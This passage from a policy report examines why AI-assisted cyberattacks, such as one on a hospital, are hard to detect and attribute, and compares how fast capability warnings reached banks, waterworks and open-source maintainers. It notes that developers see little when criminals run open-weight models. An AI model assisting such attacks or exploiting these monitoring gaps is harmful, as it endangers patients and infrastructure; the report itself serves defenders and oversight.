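- The model's developer may see suspicious requests, but not whether the attack worked. If the criminals run an open-weight model themselves, the developer sees almost nothing.
- The company that monitors the hospital's network sees unusual traffic, but not the requests that produced the attack.
- The maker of the security software on the hospital's computers sees which files the intruders touched, but usually can't tell whether AI helped them.

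The hospital has little reason to investigate the question during an attack, when its staff are trying to recover patient records. There is also no agreed standard for recording an incident as AI-related. The Paris Peace Forum planned to combine findings from these observers in an annual index, starting in November 2026.

The problem is real, although the Forum has an interest in the argument because it runs the project. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre could report a marked rise in AI-driven attacks in the autumn, yet nobody can say how many more attacks there would have been without the warnings in April and June. Evidence of misuse can't replace capability warnings because it usually arrives after someone has been harmed. The deepfake advisories show how long defenders can wait if officials rely on such evidence.

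### What the faster channels share

The fastest responses came when a warning went to a named person or organization, described something the recipient could do, and allowed the recipient to tell whoever had to do it. Bessent and Powell warned bank chief executives, who could order staff to test for flaws, and testing began within days. HAWK's designers could check the attack on their method and withdraw the method.

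Warnings that lacked one of these features often stalled. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement gives members no way to warn a hospital, and Cloudflare's chief executive could not share everything from his briefing on cryptography.

FinCEN's alert and the European Central Bank's order gave particular institutions clear instructions, but they came late. The Five Eyes statement wasn't addressed to anyone in particular, but it came early enough for a small waterworks to disconnect its pump controllers before the July attacks, if someone there saw it and could do the work.

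Open-source maintainers are the most troubling exception. Anthropic reported flaws directly to them, and they could fix the flaws without anyone's permission, but many lacked the time.
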